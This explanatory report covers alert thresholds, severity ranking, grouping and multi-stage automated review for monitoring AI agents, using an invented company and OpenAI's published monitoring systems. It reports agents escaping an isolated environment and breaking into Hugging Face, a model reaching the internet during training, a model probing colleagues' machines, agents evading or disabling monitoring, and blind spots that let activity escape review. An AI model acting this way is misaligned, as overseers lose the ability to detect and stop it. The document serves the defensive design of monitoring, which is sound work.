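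Scores change when the company updates its agents or gives them new work. If the scores of ordinary sessions rose by a quarter of a standard deviation, a threshold that used to produce 400 alerts a week would produce about 940. If they fell by the same amount, it would produce about 165. But if the scores of critical sessions fell too, the monitor would catch only about 12 of them instead of 14, so a smaller queue isn't necessarily an improvement.

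Siffer and colleagues handle gradual change by subtracting a moving average from each score. In a test on satellite measurements, their threshold stayed too high after the pattern changed because the method kept every earlier peak. They suggest keeping only the most recent peaks. The method in the spacecraft study instead limits how far the threshold can move from one period to the next.

A threshold that adjusts automatically can hide an increase in critical sessions. If more agents start copying customer data, their sessions will raise the distribution of scores, and a threshold that always flags the top 0.04% will rise with it. The queue will stay at 400 even though there are more critical sessions. Bridges and colleagues also note that a threshold that becomes stricter when traffic increases can suppress alerts during a surge, so they recommend a separate detector for unusual traffic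 volume.

A mismatch between the expected and actual number of alerts is evidence of drift. In a second test by Bridges and colleagues, a threshold that should have produced two alerts produced more than 60, because the detector's statistical model fit the traffic poorly. If the company expects 400 alerts and gets 900, it should read a sample of the new ones before it raises the threshold. It also needs to remeasure the ROC curve after each major change to the monitor or the agents, since the old threshold may correspond to a different point on the curve.

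### Different thresholds for different harms and responses

A single threshold can hide poor detection of one kind of harm, such as the log tampering in the earlier example. Separate monitors let the company choose a threshold for each, but the same reviewers must handle all their alerts. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) reports that seven fraud detectors, each set to a 10% false-alarm rate, together sent 47% of cases to review. Its developers therefore set the false-alarm limit on the combined score.

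To divide 400 reviews between two queues, the company can adjust the thresholds until the last alert it reads in each queue prevents the same expected harm. Suppose separate monitors for copying and tampering each have a d′ of 3.86, and a missed case of tampering does four times as much harm as a missed case of copying. With 15 copying sessions and 5 tampering sessions a week, the company should give about 175 reviews to copying and 225 to tampering. The monitors would then flag about 9 of the copying sessions and 3 of the tampering sessions. A single monitor with the same d′ would flag 14 in total, because two monitors produce more false alarms than one. Separate monitors are worthwhile only if each detects its own kind of harm better than a single monitor would, or if the difference in harm is large enough.

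Gao points out that an overall limit on false alarms doesn't limit them within each group of tasks. Setting a limit for every group would solve this, but several groups in Gao's tests had too few cases to calibrate a threshold. The company would have the same problem with tampering, which it sees at most about five times a week.

The threshold should also depend on what happens after a flag. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts when an agent is about to leak information. With a target of 5% false alarms per call to the model, 59% of episodes received at least one flag. The figure would have been 69% if errors were independent, but flags tended to occur in the same episodes. A reviewer might be able to check individual calls at that rate, but automatically stopping the agent at every flag would interrupt most episodes. A stricter threshold, set for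 whole episodes, caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the time of the first leak. A company could use the per-call threshold to send calls to reviewers, and stop an agent automatically only when a call passes the stricter threshold or a second detector also flags it.

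## Severity levels, ranking and grouping of alerts

A threshold determines which sessions become alerts, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The invented company's staff still have to find the session with the copied customer database among hundreds of others. Operators of chemical plants and power stations have had a similar problem for decades, and industry bodies have written standards for handling it.

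### Alarms in industrial control rooms

The two best-known documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009. The guide first appeared in 1999, and its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Both documents depend on a narrow definition of an alarm. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, describes an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act. The action also has to be timely, and an event that requires no action belongs in a log.

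By this definition, 99.64% of the company's alerts are not alarms. Plant engineers can apply the definition strictly because most of their alarms sound when a known measurement, such as a tank's pressure, passes a set value. In a process called rationalisation, they can write down in advance what each alarm means, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. They then set the alarm's priority based on the consequence and the time available. A tank that will overflow in five minutes gets a higher priority than a worn bearing that will fail next week, even if the bearing failure would cost more.

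Emerson, which sells control systems, lists these targets from the two documents and a related international standard, along with limits beyond which a plant should take action:

| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | under 12 | over 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Share of alarms at high priority | about 5% | over 15% |
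| Share at medium priority | about 15% | over 25% |
| Share at low priority | about 80% | under 50% |

ABB, another supplier, cites a stricter figure from EEMUA 191 of less than one alarm every ten minutes during steady operation, or under six an hour. The two figures are compatible if six an hour is the goal and twelve the maximum, and Chemical Engineering describes twelve an hour as the most an operator can manage. It adds that the targets come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees, so they are a reasonable starting point, but experiments have not established them as limits.

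The hourly figures don't transfer well to the company. An operator who receives twelve alarms an hour has five minutes for each and usually knows the right response, but a reviewer who spends 15 minutes reading a session log can handle only four alerts an hour. The limit on bursts is more useful, because an average can hide a burst. If 100 of the week's 400 alerts arrive in one hour, the company has a problem that the weekly total doesn't show.

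The targets for each priority are also easy to misread. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* describes a common question in training courses about whether the shares apply to the alarms engineers have configured or to those operators receive. Emerson's figures are for alarms received, and the difference can be large. If 5% of alarm types have high priority but each sounds ten times as often as each other type, about 34% of the alarms an operator receives will be high priority.

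People also tend to assign high priority too often. In a thesis on one company's alarm records, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard's limit. People who set priorities have a reason to rate alarms high, since they may be blamed if an alarm they rated low turns out to matter.

A company could meet the 5% target just by adding trivial alerts. If 20 of its 100 alerts are at the top level, adding 300 trivial ones brings the share down to 5%, but staff still get 20 urgent calls. The number of top-level alerts per person is therefore a better measure than their share.

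### Fixed levels and continuous ranking

With fixed severity levels, everyone knows in advance which alerts require a call at night, and an auditor can check whether staff got those calls. But alerts within a level have no order, and two nearly identical alerts can get different levels. A continuous ranking uses all the information in the monitor's scores, so staff who can read only some of the queue will read the highest-scoring alerts. The ranking doesn't determine when to wake somebody, though, because some alert will be at the top even in a week without critical sessions.

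Using severity levels to determine the response, and a ranking to determine the order in which people read alerts within each level, avoids most of these problems. To test a ranking, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of only the top alerts, up to the number analysts can handle in a day, and comparing the result with a simple ordering by severity.

Suppose the company takes its 400 highest-scoring sessions and divides them by score according to the control-room shares. On the bell-curve model, the critical sessions would be spread like this:

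| Level | Alerts a week | Critical sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 7.3 | 36% |
| Medium | 60 | 3.1 | 5% |
| Low | 320 | 3.4 | 1% |

A person who received three top-level alerts a day would find more than a third of them critical, compared with 0.36% in the original queue. But nearly half of the critical sessions that reach the 400 are at the lower two levels, and a quarter are at the lowest. Whether people catch those sessions depends on how they treat alerts labelled as probably unimportant.

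### Likelihood alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a "likelihood alarm display", which also indicates how probable the event is. People did a tracking task while deciding whether four displayed numbers came from a signal, and a simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily increase the demands on it.

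Later experiments measured how people respond at each level. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 master's students a simulated job at a chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When it flagged a container, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair it, with no way to check whether the alarm was right. Thirty in every 100 containers were faulty, and each system raised 68 alerts and had a d′ of 1.7. The systems differed only in their number of alert levels.

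| Alarm system | Alert | Share that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not change significantly.

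The figures in the table may explain why. About 29 of the 68 alerts were true, and in the two-level system 14 of these were red and 15 were yellow. The students answered every red alert but fewer than a quarter of the yellow ones. If they chose among the yellow alerts at random, they would have repaired about 17 or 18 of the 29 faulty containers, compared with about 16 under a single level. With two levels, the students ignored only yellow alerts, which were more often false than red ones, but about half of the faulty containers had yellow alerts.

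In an earlier experiment with the same task, students answered about 70% of alarms from a one-level system. With two levels, they answered 99% of the likely alarms and 31% of the warnings. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) also found that people with likelihood information may respond less often overall but are more likely to respond to true signals. The benefit was clearest under a heavy workload.

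The third level may have added less than the results suggest. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the students mostly responded to amber as they did to red, and to yellow as if there were no alert. A system with one level and a stricter threshold might have worked just as well. A company with five severity levels could check its records to see whether staff respond to some of them, such as levels 3, 4 and 5, in the same way and so effectively use them as one level.

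Unlike the students, the company's reviewers can check an alert, and being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect in Manzey's experiments. The company should still expect reviewers to pay less attention to its 320 low-level alerts because they are labelled "low", and those alerts include three or four critical sessions a week.

### Probability, harm and time

Likelihood alarms show how probable an event is, while the priority of a control-room alarm reflects how bad the event would be and how soon someone must act. Monitoring tools often combine these in one number called "severity". A reviewer who sees a 6 out of 10 then can't tell whether it means strong evidence of a minor problem or weak evidence of a disaster.

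Consider three alerts at the invented company:

| Alert | Probability that it is true | Harm if true | Expected harm | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opened a restricted file without permission | 90% | $2,000 | $1,800 | Days |
| An agent scheduled the deletion of the only backup | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | Eight hours |
| An agent is copying the customer database | 6% | $500,000 | $30,000 | Ten minutes |

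Ranking by probability puts the restricted file first and the copying last, while ranking by expected harm puts the backup first. The best order for a single reviewer is to check the copying immediately, then the backup, which will still be there in ten minutes, and to leave the restricted file until the next day. No single score contains enough information to produce this order.

Separate fields are also easier to correct. New evidence changes the probability, while learning that the database contains only test data changes the harm. The company can check the probability field against results, since about 6 in every 100 alerts marked 6% should turn out to be true. It can't check a combined score this way, because nobody can say how often a "6 out of 10" ought to be right.

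### Adding weak signals

The monitor might see several signs of trouble that are each too weak to matter. Suppose three separate detectors look at the session in which the coding agent copied the database. The first sign is 20 times as common in critical sessions as in routine ones, the next 15 times and the last 10 times. If the signs are independent, the odds form of Bayes' rule lets the company multiply these likelihood ratios:

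| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the session is critical | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | 1 to 50,000 | 0.002% |
| The agent opened a password file it did not need | 20 | 1 to 2,500 | 0.04% |
| It read far more of the database than the task required | 15 | 1 to 167 | 0.6% |
| It contacted a server that no agent had used before | 10 | 1 to 17 | 5.7% |

Even the strongest of the three signs alone raises the session's probability only to 0.04%, below the 0.5% cut-off for the top 400. Together, the three signs raise it to more than ten times the cut-off. A system that applies a separate threshold to each sign and discards whatever falls below it would miss this session.

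The 5.7% figure depends heavily on the three signs being independent. Suppose each sign appears in 3% of routine sessions, and the three appear in 60%, 45% and 30% of critical ones. If they are independent, about 27 routine sessions and 1.6 critical ones will have all three signs each week, so about 5.7% of the sessions with all three are critical. But if the company also runs 1,000 harmless database migrations a week that need a password, read whole tables and write to a new server, more than 1,000 routine sessions will have all three signs, and only about 0.16% of the sessions with all three will be critical. The company can check for this by counting the sessions that have all three signs, without knowing which are critical.

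Warning signs can also be spread over several sessions. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm, and cooperation between agents that is visible only when they are viewed as a group. He thought a system should treat it as a warning sign when an agent is refused access and then tries another route.

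Signs become less informative when they are added up over a long period, though, because harmless accounts accumulate them too. If a harmless account runs 20 sessions a week, the chance that it shows the password sign at least once is about 46%. For an account with one critical session among the 20, the chance is about 78%. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 20 for a single session to 1.7 for the whole week. A detector that looks across sessions needs more specific patterns, such as the same agent taking all three steps in order against the same database.

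### Deduplication, grouping and suppression

Ranking does not change the number of alerts. To reduce it, security teams merge repeated alerts, group related ones into a single case, or suppress some.

**Deduplication** merges alerts that match in chosen respects, such as the rule and the file involved. This reduces repeated alerts, which can be dangerous. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a 1984 observation that plant operators tend to acknowledge alarms that keep switching on and off before finding their source, so dangerous conditions can develop. But the merged alert may hide a change. If an agent opens a restricted file 40 times with permission and then sends it to an outside server, an alert that records only "restricted file opened, 41 times" looks harmless. The system should raise a new alert when the destination, the account or the amount of data changes.

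**Grouping** combines different alerts from the same session or actor into one case. In the 03:42 attack at the supercomputing centre, one server set off 1,100 alerts. Grouping by server would have turned them into one case with a very unusual count. Grouping by source would also have turned the same attacker's five scans a month earlier into a case, if the system had kept the alerts for long enough.

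Evidence from working security centres is otherwise limited. Ndichu and colleagues found that most of the representative studies on linking alerts into incidents used public benchmarks or simulations. They list DeepCASE, a 2022 system that analyses security events in the context of surrounding events, as one of the few systems that researchers have tested in the field with analysts involved.

Suppose 3,000 of the invented company's 5,018 alerts come from 150 accounts that run the same jobs every night. If the company groups the alerts from each of these accounts into one case, the queue will shrink to 2,168 items. Staff who open 400 items at random will then reach an average of 3.3 critical sessions instead of 1.4, provided that reading a case takes no longer than reading an alert.

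If 4 of the 18 flagged critical sessions happened in those 150 accounts, and reviewers judge each case by its first alert, they will reach 2.6 critical sessions a week. That is still an improvement, but they will miss all four, whichever cases they open. A case should therefore take the highest severity of any alert in it, display that alert first, and reopen when a more serious one arrives. Grouping can also separate related alerts. Grouping by session separates the steps of an agent that spreads its work over several sessions, and grouping by agent separates agents that work as a team.

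**Suppression** stops an alert from reaching anyone. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists several forms used in control rooms, including suppressing alarms from out-of-service equipment, "shelving" (an operator temporarily silences an alarm) and "eclipsing" (a more serious alarm about a measurement replaces a milder one). Eclipsing is fairly safe because the remaining alarm covers the same problem. The blanket rules that security analysts write under pressure are much riskier. Ndichu and colleagues warn that these rules can create blind spots for skilled attackers to exploit.

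A long record of false alerts is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a rule has produced 200 alerts about nightly backups and all were harmless, the share of critical sessions among such alerts could still be as high as 1.5%, which is four times the average in the company's queue. The company would need about 30,000 harmless alerts in a row to bring that upper limit below the cost rule's 0.01% by counting alone.

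A better reason to suppress alerts is that somebody knows why they are harmless. The rule "Ignore the backup account" would hide any agent that misused that account. The rule "Ignore copies from the backup account to the company's own storage between 2 and 3 a.m., up to the usual size" would remove nearly as many alerts and still let through an alert about a copy to an outside server. Each rule needs an owner and an expiry date. The company should keep the suppressed alerts so that it can test the rules on past critical cases and read a sample of what they remove.

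People may still not understand the alerts that remain when there are fewer of them. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* discusses factors other than the number of alarms and gives plants a method for assessing whether each high-priority alarm helps the operator.

### Paging at OpenAI

OpenAI pages staff immediately, at any hour, only for its most severe alerts, such as those about a violation of a critical security boundary. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For worrying behaviour in general, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detection. It described these procedures, part of its expanded monitoring, in an August 2026 technical report on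 an incident the month before, when its agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the time of the report, OpenAI was also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

The 30-minute rule sets a very lenient criterion, in the sense used in signal detection theory, because it pauses a session when there is doubt. A reviewer working through a routine queue will usually close a doubtful alert. In June, for example, staff investigated an early alert and let the evaluation continue. The rule is practical only if pages are rare and fairly precise. It would cause at most 13 needless pauses a week if applied to the 20 high-level alerts in the earlier table, but it could stop about 5,000 harmless sessions if applied to all 5,018 alerts.

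OpenAI published a fuller account of its monitoring, including several stages of automated review, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company described a training run in September in which a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but it was a real event rather than a replay.

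The top level may also be too narrow. AiNews reported in March 2026 that an OpenAI system had reviewed tens of millions of sessions by the company's internal coding agents over about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare, high-stakes behaviour such as a model coherently scheming against its developers. The top level could have been empty because nothing so serious happened, because the monitor missed it, or because the definition excluded events that deserved an immediate response. By August, OpenAI's example of a most severe alert was a security violation, which staff can recognise without deciding whether the model was scheming.

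### Misses in severity assignment

Assigning a severity level, whether a person or a model does it, is another detection decision, with its own hits, misses and false alarms. If the company's monitor flags 18 of the 20 critical sessions and the severity step puts 70% of those at the top level, 12.6 of them trigger an immediate call. The other 5.4 wait in the queue. A reviewer may read them later, but an agent can copy a database in minutes, so a late review may prevent little of the harm.

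Severity ratings often depend on the harm already done. In July 2026, OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved inside the company. It rated all the actions that the safeguards missed as low-severity. In one of them, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, connected to other running machines belonging to its user, and tried without success to connect to machines belonging to other employees. The failed attempts did little damage, which supports a low rating. But a model that tries to enter other people's machines without a good reason might succeed next time, and a rating based on what it was trying to do would be higher.

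Two serious monitoring failures at OpenAI, disclosed in October 2026, were also rated below the level that pages security staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

The system usually assigns a severity level when the least information about the event is available. It should reassess the level whenever the session produces another alert or a reviewer adds information, and raising a level should be easier than lowering it. Where the harm could be very large and the evidence is unclear, the company can have the system choose the higher level, as long as the company tracks how many extra pages this causes.

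Alerts rated too low are hard to find because people rarely look closely at the lowest level. The company could have a second person rate a random sample of alerts without seeing their assigned level. If the 320 low-level alerts include 3.4 critical sessions, a sample of 50 of these alerts a week would contain about one critical session every two weeks. That is too few to estimate the miss rate quickly, but each one would give the company a specific reason to change how it assigns severity.

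## Automated review before a person is alerted

If the company raises its threshold until the monitor produces only 400 alerts a week, the monitor will miss about four of the 18 critical sessions it now flags. The company can avoid most of that loss by having other software check the alerts before a person sees them. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a fast first stage examines everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, and slower, more accurate stages discard the false alarms.

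### What each stage gains and loses

Suppose a language model rereads every session the monitor flags, and keeps 95% of the critical alerts and 5% of the routine ones. On average, 17.1 of the 18 critical alerts and 250 of the 5,000 routine ones remain. The queue shrinks to about 267 alerts, with a precision of 6.4%, and contains 85.5% of the week's critical sessions (0.9 × 0.95). Staff can read all of these alerts. If they recognise 70% of the critical ones, they will find about 12 critical sessions a week, compared with 9.7 under the capacity rule and about one if they read 400 of the original alerts at random.

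About one alert in 16 is now critical instead of one in 279, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But the routine alerts that remain after two checks probably look more like critical ones than the average routine alert did.

The company could add an investigating agent that keeps 95% of the remaining critical alerts and 20% of the others:

| Stages in use | Alerts a week | Critical alerts | Precision | Critical sessions surviving |
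|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 5,018 | 18.0 | 0.36% | 90% |
| Monitor and reviewer model | 267 | 17.1 | 6.4% | 85.5% |
| Monitor, reviewer model and investigating agent | 66 | 16.2 | 25% | 81% |

With the agent, the system would miss almost one more critical session a week, and staff could read all 267 alerts without it. The agent is worth adding only if staff use the time it saves to recognise more of the critical alerts. They would need to recognise at least 74% of them, instead of 70%, to find as many as before.

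The cheapest stage comes first to keep costs down. If a language model costs $0.10 per session, having it read the monitor's alerts costs about $500 a week, while having it read all 1,000,000 sessions costs $100,000. The larger sum might still be worth paying, because the two sessions the monitor misses each week cost $1 million at the earlier figure of $500,000 per miss, and the model might prevent nearly all of that loss. But if it raised false alarms on 0.1% of the unflagged sessions, it would add nearly 1,000 alerts a week, and the company would still need the investigating agent. If sessions were long and cost $2 each to read, reading them all would cost more than the harm it prevented.

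A more lenient monitor doesn't necessarily help either. To flag 19 critical sessions instead of 18, the monitor would have to raise about 13,400 false alerts. The reviewer model would then need a stricter threshold to keep the queue within 400, which would make it discard about as many more critical alerts as the monitor gained. Under the bell-curve model, about 17.4 critical sessions would reach the staff with either monitor setting.

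### When the stages make the same mistakes

Multiplying 90% by 95% is correct if the company measured the 95% on alerts the monitor had already flagged. If it tested the reviewer model on all kinds of critical sessions, the multiplication is correct only if the monitor and the reviewer model make errors independently.

In a longer cascade, the overlap between the stages' errors can make a large difference to how many critical sessions get through. Suppose four stages each detect 80% of critical sessions when tested separately. If their errors are independent, 41% of critical sessions get through all four. If all four miss the same sessions, 80% get through, because the first stage has already removed every session the later ones would miss. If no two stages miss the same session, only 20% get through. The company can measure the actual rate by running the same critical cases through the whole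 cascade.

Shared blind spots therefore lower the overall detection rate less than one might expect, but they make the misses much harder to discover. Suppose the company has the reviewer model check every session the monitor did not flag. If the two make errors independently, the reviewer should find nearly all the critical sessions the monitor missed. If they have the same blind spots, the reviewer will find none, and the company may conclude that the monitor misses nothing.

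An acceptable average can also hide a low detection rate for one type of critical session. In the earlier example, the monitor flags all 15 sessions in which an agent copies data and 3 of the 5 in which an agent tampers with its logs. If every critical alert that the reviewer model discards concerns tampering, 85.5% of all critical sessions still reach a person, but only 42% of the tampering sessions do. If tampering became as common as copying, the overall figure would drop to 71% without any change in the software.

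Staff can also get too many false alerts when the reviewer model misjudges the same harmless sessions as the monitor. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 false alerts come from nightly jobs that look like data theft, and the reviewer model passes on half of them. Even if it passes on only 5% of the other 2,000, about 1,600 false alerts will reach the staff, four times as many as they can read.

Two programs are likely to make the same mistakes if they read the same text. A web page that causes an agent to wrongly treat copying a database as permitted may cause the reviewer model to make the same error. A check against network records is less vulnerable, because the text of the web page doesn't change how much data left the network.

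A cascade also differs from defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated environments and monitoring, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit harm. In a cascade, every stage has to pass the alert on, so if an early stage fails to do so, the later stages never receive the session.

### OpenAI's four layers

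OpenAI published a description of its internal cascade on 29 October 2026. It has four automated layers, followed by a human response:

| Layer | What it examines | What it looks for or does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flags anything that might be worrying, at the cost of many false alarms |
| 1: reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations |
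| 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of the task | Reconstructs what happened, and can run code in an isolated environment |
| 3: automated investigation | The transcript together with network logs and other records | Decides whether to alert a person, on sensitive workloads |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text, and a probe is a small classifier that developers train to recognise patterns in them. In the session where the coding agent copied the customer database, a probe might react when the agent decided to use the password it had found. The reviewer model could read the engineer's request, which was only to repair a test. The investigating agent could search the earlier history for permission, and the network logs would show whether any data had left.

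According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, layer 2 has two investigators. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its isolated environment, and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers would want to study. Separating the two should keep many true but minor cases out of the urgent queue without discarding them.

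Running the layers in this order can miss harm that builds up slowly. Layer 2, the investigator, can read the agent's whole history, but it starts only after layer 1, the reviewer model, finds something suspicious in the recent part. If an agent leaves several weak signs hours apart and none is enough for layer 1 to flag, layer 2 never starts, even though it could have connected them.

Frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding them for what they do, and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the sensitivity of the probes. Skipping them removes one point at which the cascade could miss a critical event, but it means OpenAI must run the more expensive model on all of this work. The reviewer model runs after every turn, and again each time an agent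 condenses its history to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Even with four layers, false alarms limit how OpenAI can use the alerts. Diario TI reports that OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for alerts from frontier training. For other work, it pages them only during working hours, and it has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic.

No stage can catch activity that never enters the cascade. OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where its misalignment monitors were not running. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, also found ways for activity to escape review in an earlier version of the system. If 5% of the invented company's sessions bypassed its monitor, and those sessions were as likely as others to be critical, the share of critical sessions that reach staff would drop from 85.5%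 to 81%.

An alert that passes every automated check can still fail to reach a person. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had taken the instruction to cover monitoring notifications.

OpenAI's customers get a different version, which doesn't routinely send cases to reviewers at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can stop some conversations automatically but can only send an alert for others. It does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, an older interface. An action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action. The alert gives at most a category of concern, so the customer needs its own records to find out what happened.

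### Passing on a random share of unflagged traffic

OpenAI sends the reviewer model all the traffic its probes flag and a random 5% of the traffic they don't. OpenAI says it includes the random sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. Developers train probes on examples of known misbehaviour, so they have little basis for assuming that a probe will react to something new.

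At the invented company, a 5% sample would contain about 49,700 sessions a week, ten times as many as the monitor flags, but only about one critical session every ten weeks. If the reviewer model kept 5% of the harmless sessions, as it does with the monitor's alerts, it would add almost 2,500 alerts a week to the queue. Its false-alarm rate should be much lower on ordinary sessions, since the monitor's alerts already looked suspicious. At a rate of 0.1%, it would add about 50 alerts a week.

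The sample would catch very few of the critical sessions the monitor misses, but it would let the company estimate how many there are. Each critical session in the sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic. If the monitor misses two a week, the sample will include about one every ten weeks. If a new kind of attack raises that to ten a week, the sample will include about five in ten weeks. Even five would be a good reason to investigate the monitor.

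Sampling also makes it harder to evade the monitor repeatedly. An agent whose misbehaviour never triggers the monitor has a 5% chance of review in one session, but about a 51% chance of at least one review in 14 sessions, if the system samples each session independently. Sampling does not help if the reviewer model overlooks the same behaviour. People would have to read some of the sampled sessions themselves to find out whether it does, and because so few sessions are critical, they would also need to test the reviewer model on known cases.

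### The system of March 2026

OpenAI's earlier system for its internal coding agents was much simpler. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a single reviewer, based on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read the agents' reasoning and tool use after each session and sent suspicious cases to people.

Reviewing a session only after it ends can be too late. If an agent copies a database in the first hour of an eight-hour session, the reviewer model won't start reading for another seven hours. By contrast, when a model in training reached the internet in the September incident, staff could investigate while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

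*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents* mentions tens of millions of sessions, from which the March system raised only the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts described earlier. At that rate, the invented company's 1,000,000 weekly sessions would produce between 10 and 100 alerts, which its staff could easily read. But a monitor with a strict threshold would raise few alerts whether or not it was missing anything. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, which is evidence that the system could detect what the testers tried.

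The October description gives more detail about the design. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on the model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol did better partly because the monitoring instructions had been written to suit it. The comparison suggests that the choice of reviewer model matters, but the description includes no detection rates, so readers can't tell how many critical events even the best model misses.

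### Filters for security alerts

Security operations centres also use AI to filter and rank alerts, and people can easily misjudge these tools by looking only at how much work they save. The invented company's reviewer model removes about 95% of the queue and loses 5% of the critical alerts. Deleting 95% of alerts at random would save the same amount of work but lose 95% of the critical ones. Accuracy would again be misleading, since discarding every alert would score 99.64%, compared with the reviewer model's 95%.

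In a May 2026 survey of 87 core studies of AI for reviewing alerts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the queue a filter removes at a fixed miss rate. They also recommend training filters on earlier alerts, testing them on later ones, and reporting how performance declines over time. A random split would let a filter learn from alerts that arrived after the ones it is tested on.

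Their recommendations are less demanding for assistants based on language models. The main measures are how often the assistant invents information, how much it changes investigation time, how well it resists instructions planted in its input, and how heavy the workload feels to analysts. None of these directly measures missed attacks. An assistant that halved investigation time but led analysts to dismiss twice as many real attacks could still score better on most of these measures.

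Only a small share of the studies comes from working security centres. Most of the rest used public datasets or simulations, as with the studies on linking alerts. The survey gives its highest grade to peer-reviewed trials in which analysts took part, including two by Ban, who co-wrote the survey. Colleagues without a conflict of interest graded the survey authors' own work. The survey places a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot in a lower category, with other evidence from vendors and preprints.

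Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, counted missed attacks in part of their evaluation. Their assistant learns which information analysts consulted in past investigations and suggests what to look at for a new alert. They had no suitable records from real analysts, so they used two public sets of network data to train software that simulated analysts. With the assistant's help, the simulated analysts missed 1.5% fewer attacks on one set and 10% fewer on the other, with false positives below 1%. Real analysts might benefit less, because the assistant had learned from the same simulated analysts that it then helped.

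In another experiment, 13 people who were not security analysts classified events 21.1% more accurately with the assistant and took 24% less time. Accuracy is a poor substitute for a count of misses here, because participants chose among several classes of event, and confusing two kinds of attack counted as an error even though it would still have raised the alarm. The gain could come from fewer such confusions, fewer missed attacks, or both.

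### Alerts that no person sees

Once software closes an alert, nobody may learn that it was critical. The company's reviewer model closes about 4,750 alerts a week, of which about 0.9 are critical. If staff reread a random 100 of them every week, they would find about one critical alert a year. They would find more by choosing alerts that the model closed by a narrow margin, or those where an error would do the most harm, but they couldn't estimate the overall miss rate from that selection.

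Some filters learn from past alerts which patterns are usually false alarms, so they can also spread past mistakes. If somebody wrongly closed critical alerts in those records, the filter learns to close similar ones, and its closures may become training data for the next version. The company should label which closures a person checked and train mainly on those.

An automated investigator usually summarises the alerts that reach people. This saves a lot of reading, but a reviewer who trusts the summary no longer adds a separate judgement. Suppose the investigator misdescribes 10% of the 17.1 critical alerts, for example by reporting that an agent copied test data when it copied customer data. Staff who read only the summaries would miss all of those. If they recognised 70% of the others, they would find 10.8 critical sessions a week instead of 12.

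Singh and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on an AI's recommendations. Delaying the recommendation can reduce this, but it may lead experienced analysts to give the AI too little weight. Their assistant instead shows evidence for and against each kind of event without recommending an answer. The company could similarly have the investigator quote the log lines behind each claim and present the best evidence that the session was critical and the best evidence that it was harmless.

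### Reviewers that read written reasoning

OpenAI's reviewer model depends partly on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it states that intention in its reasoning.

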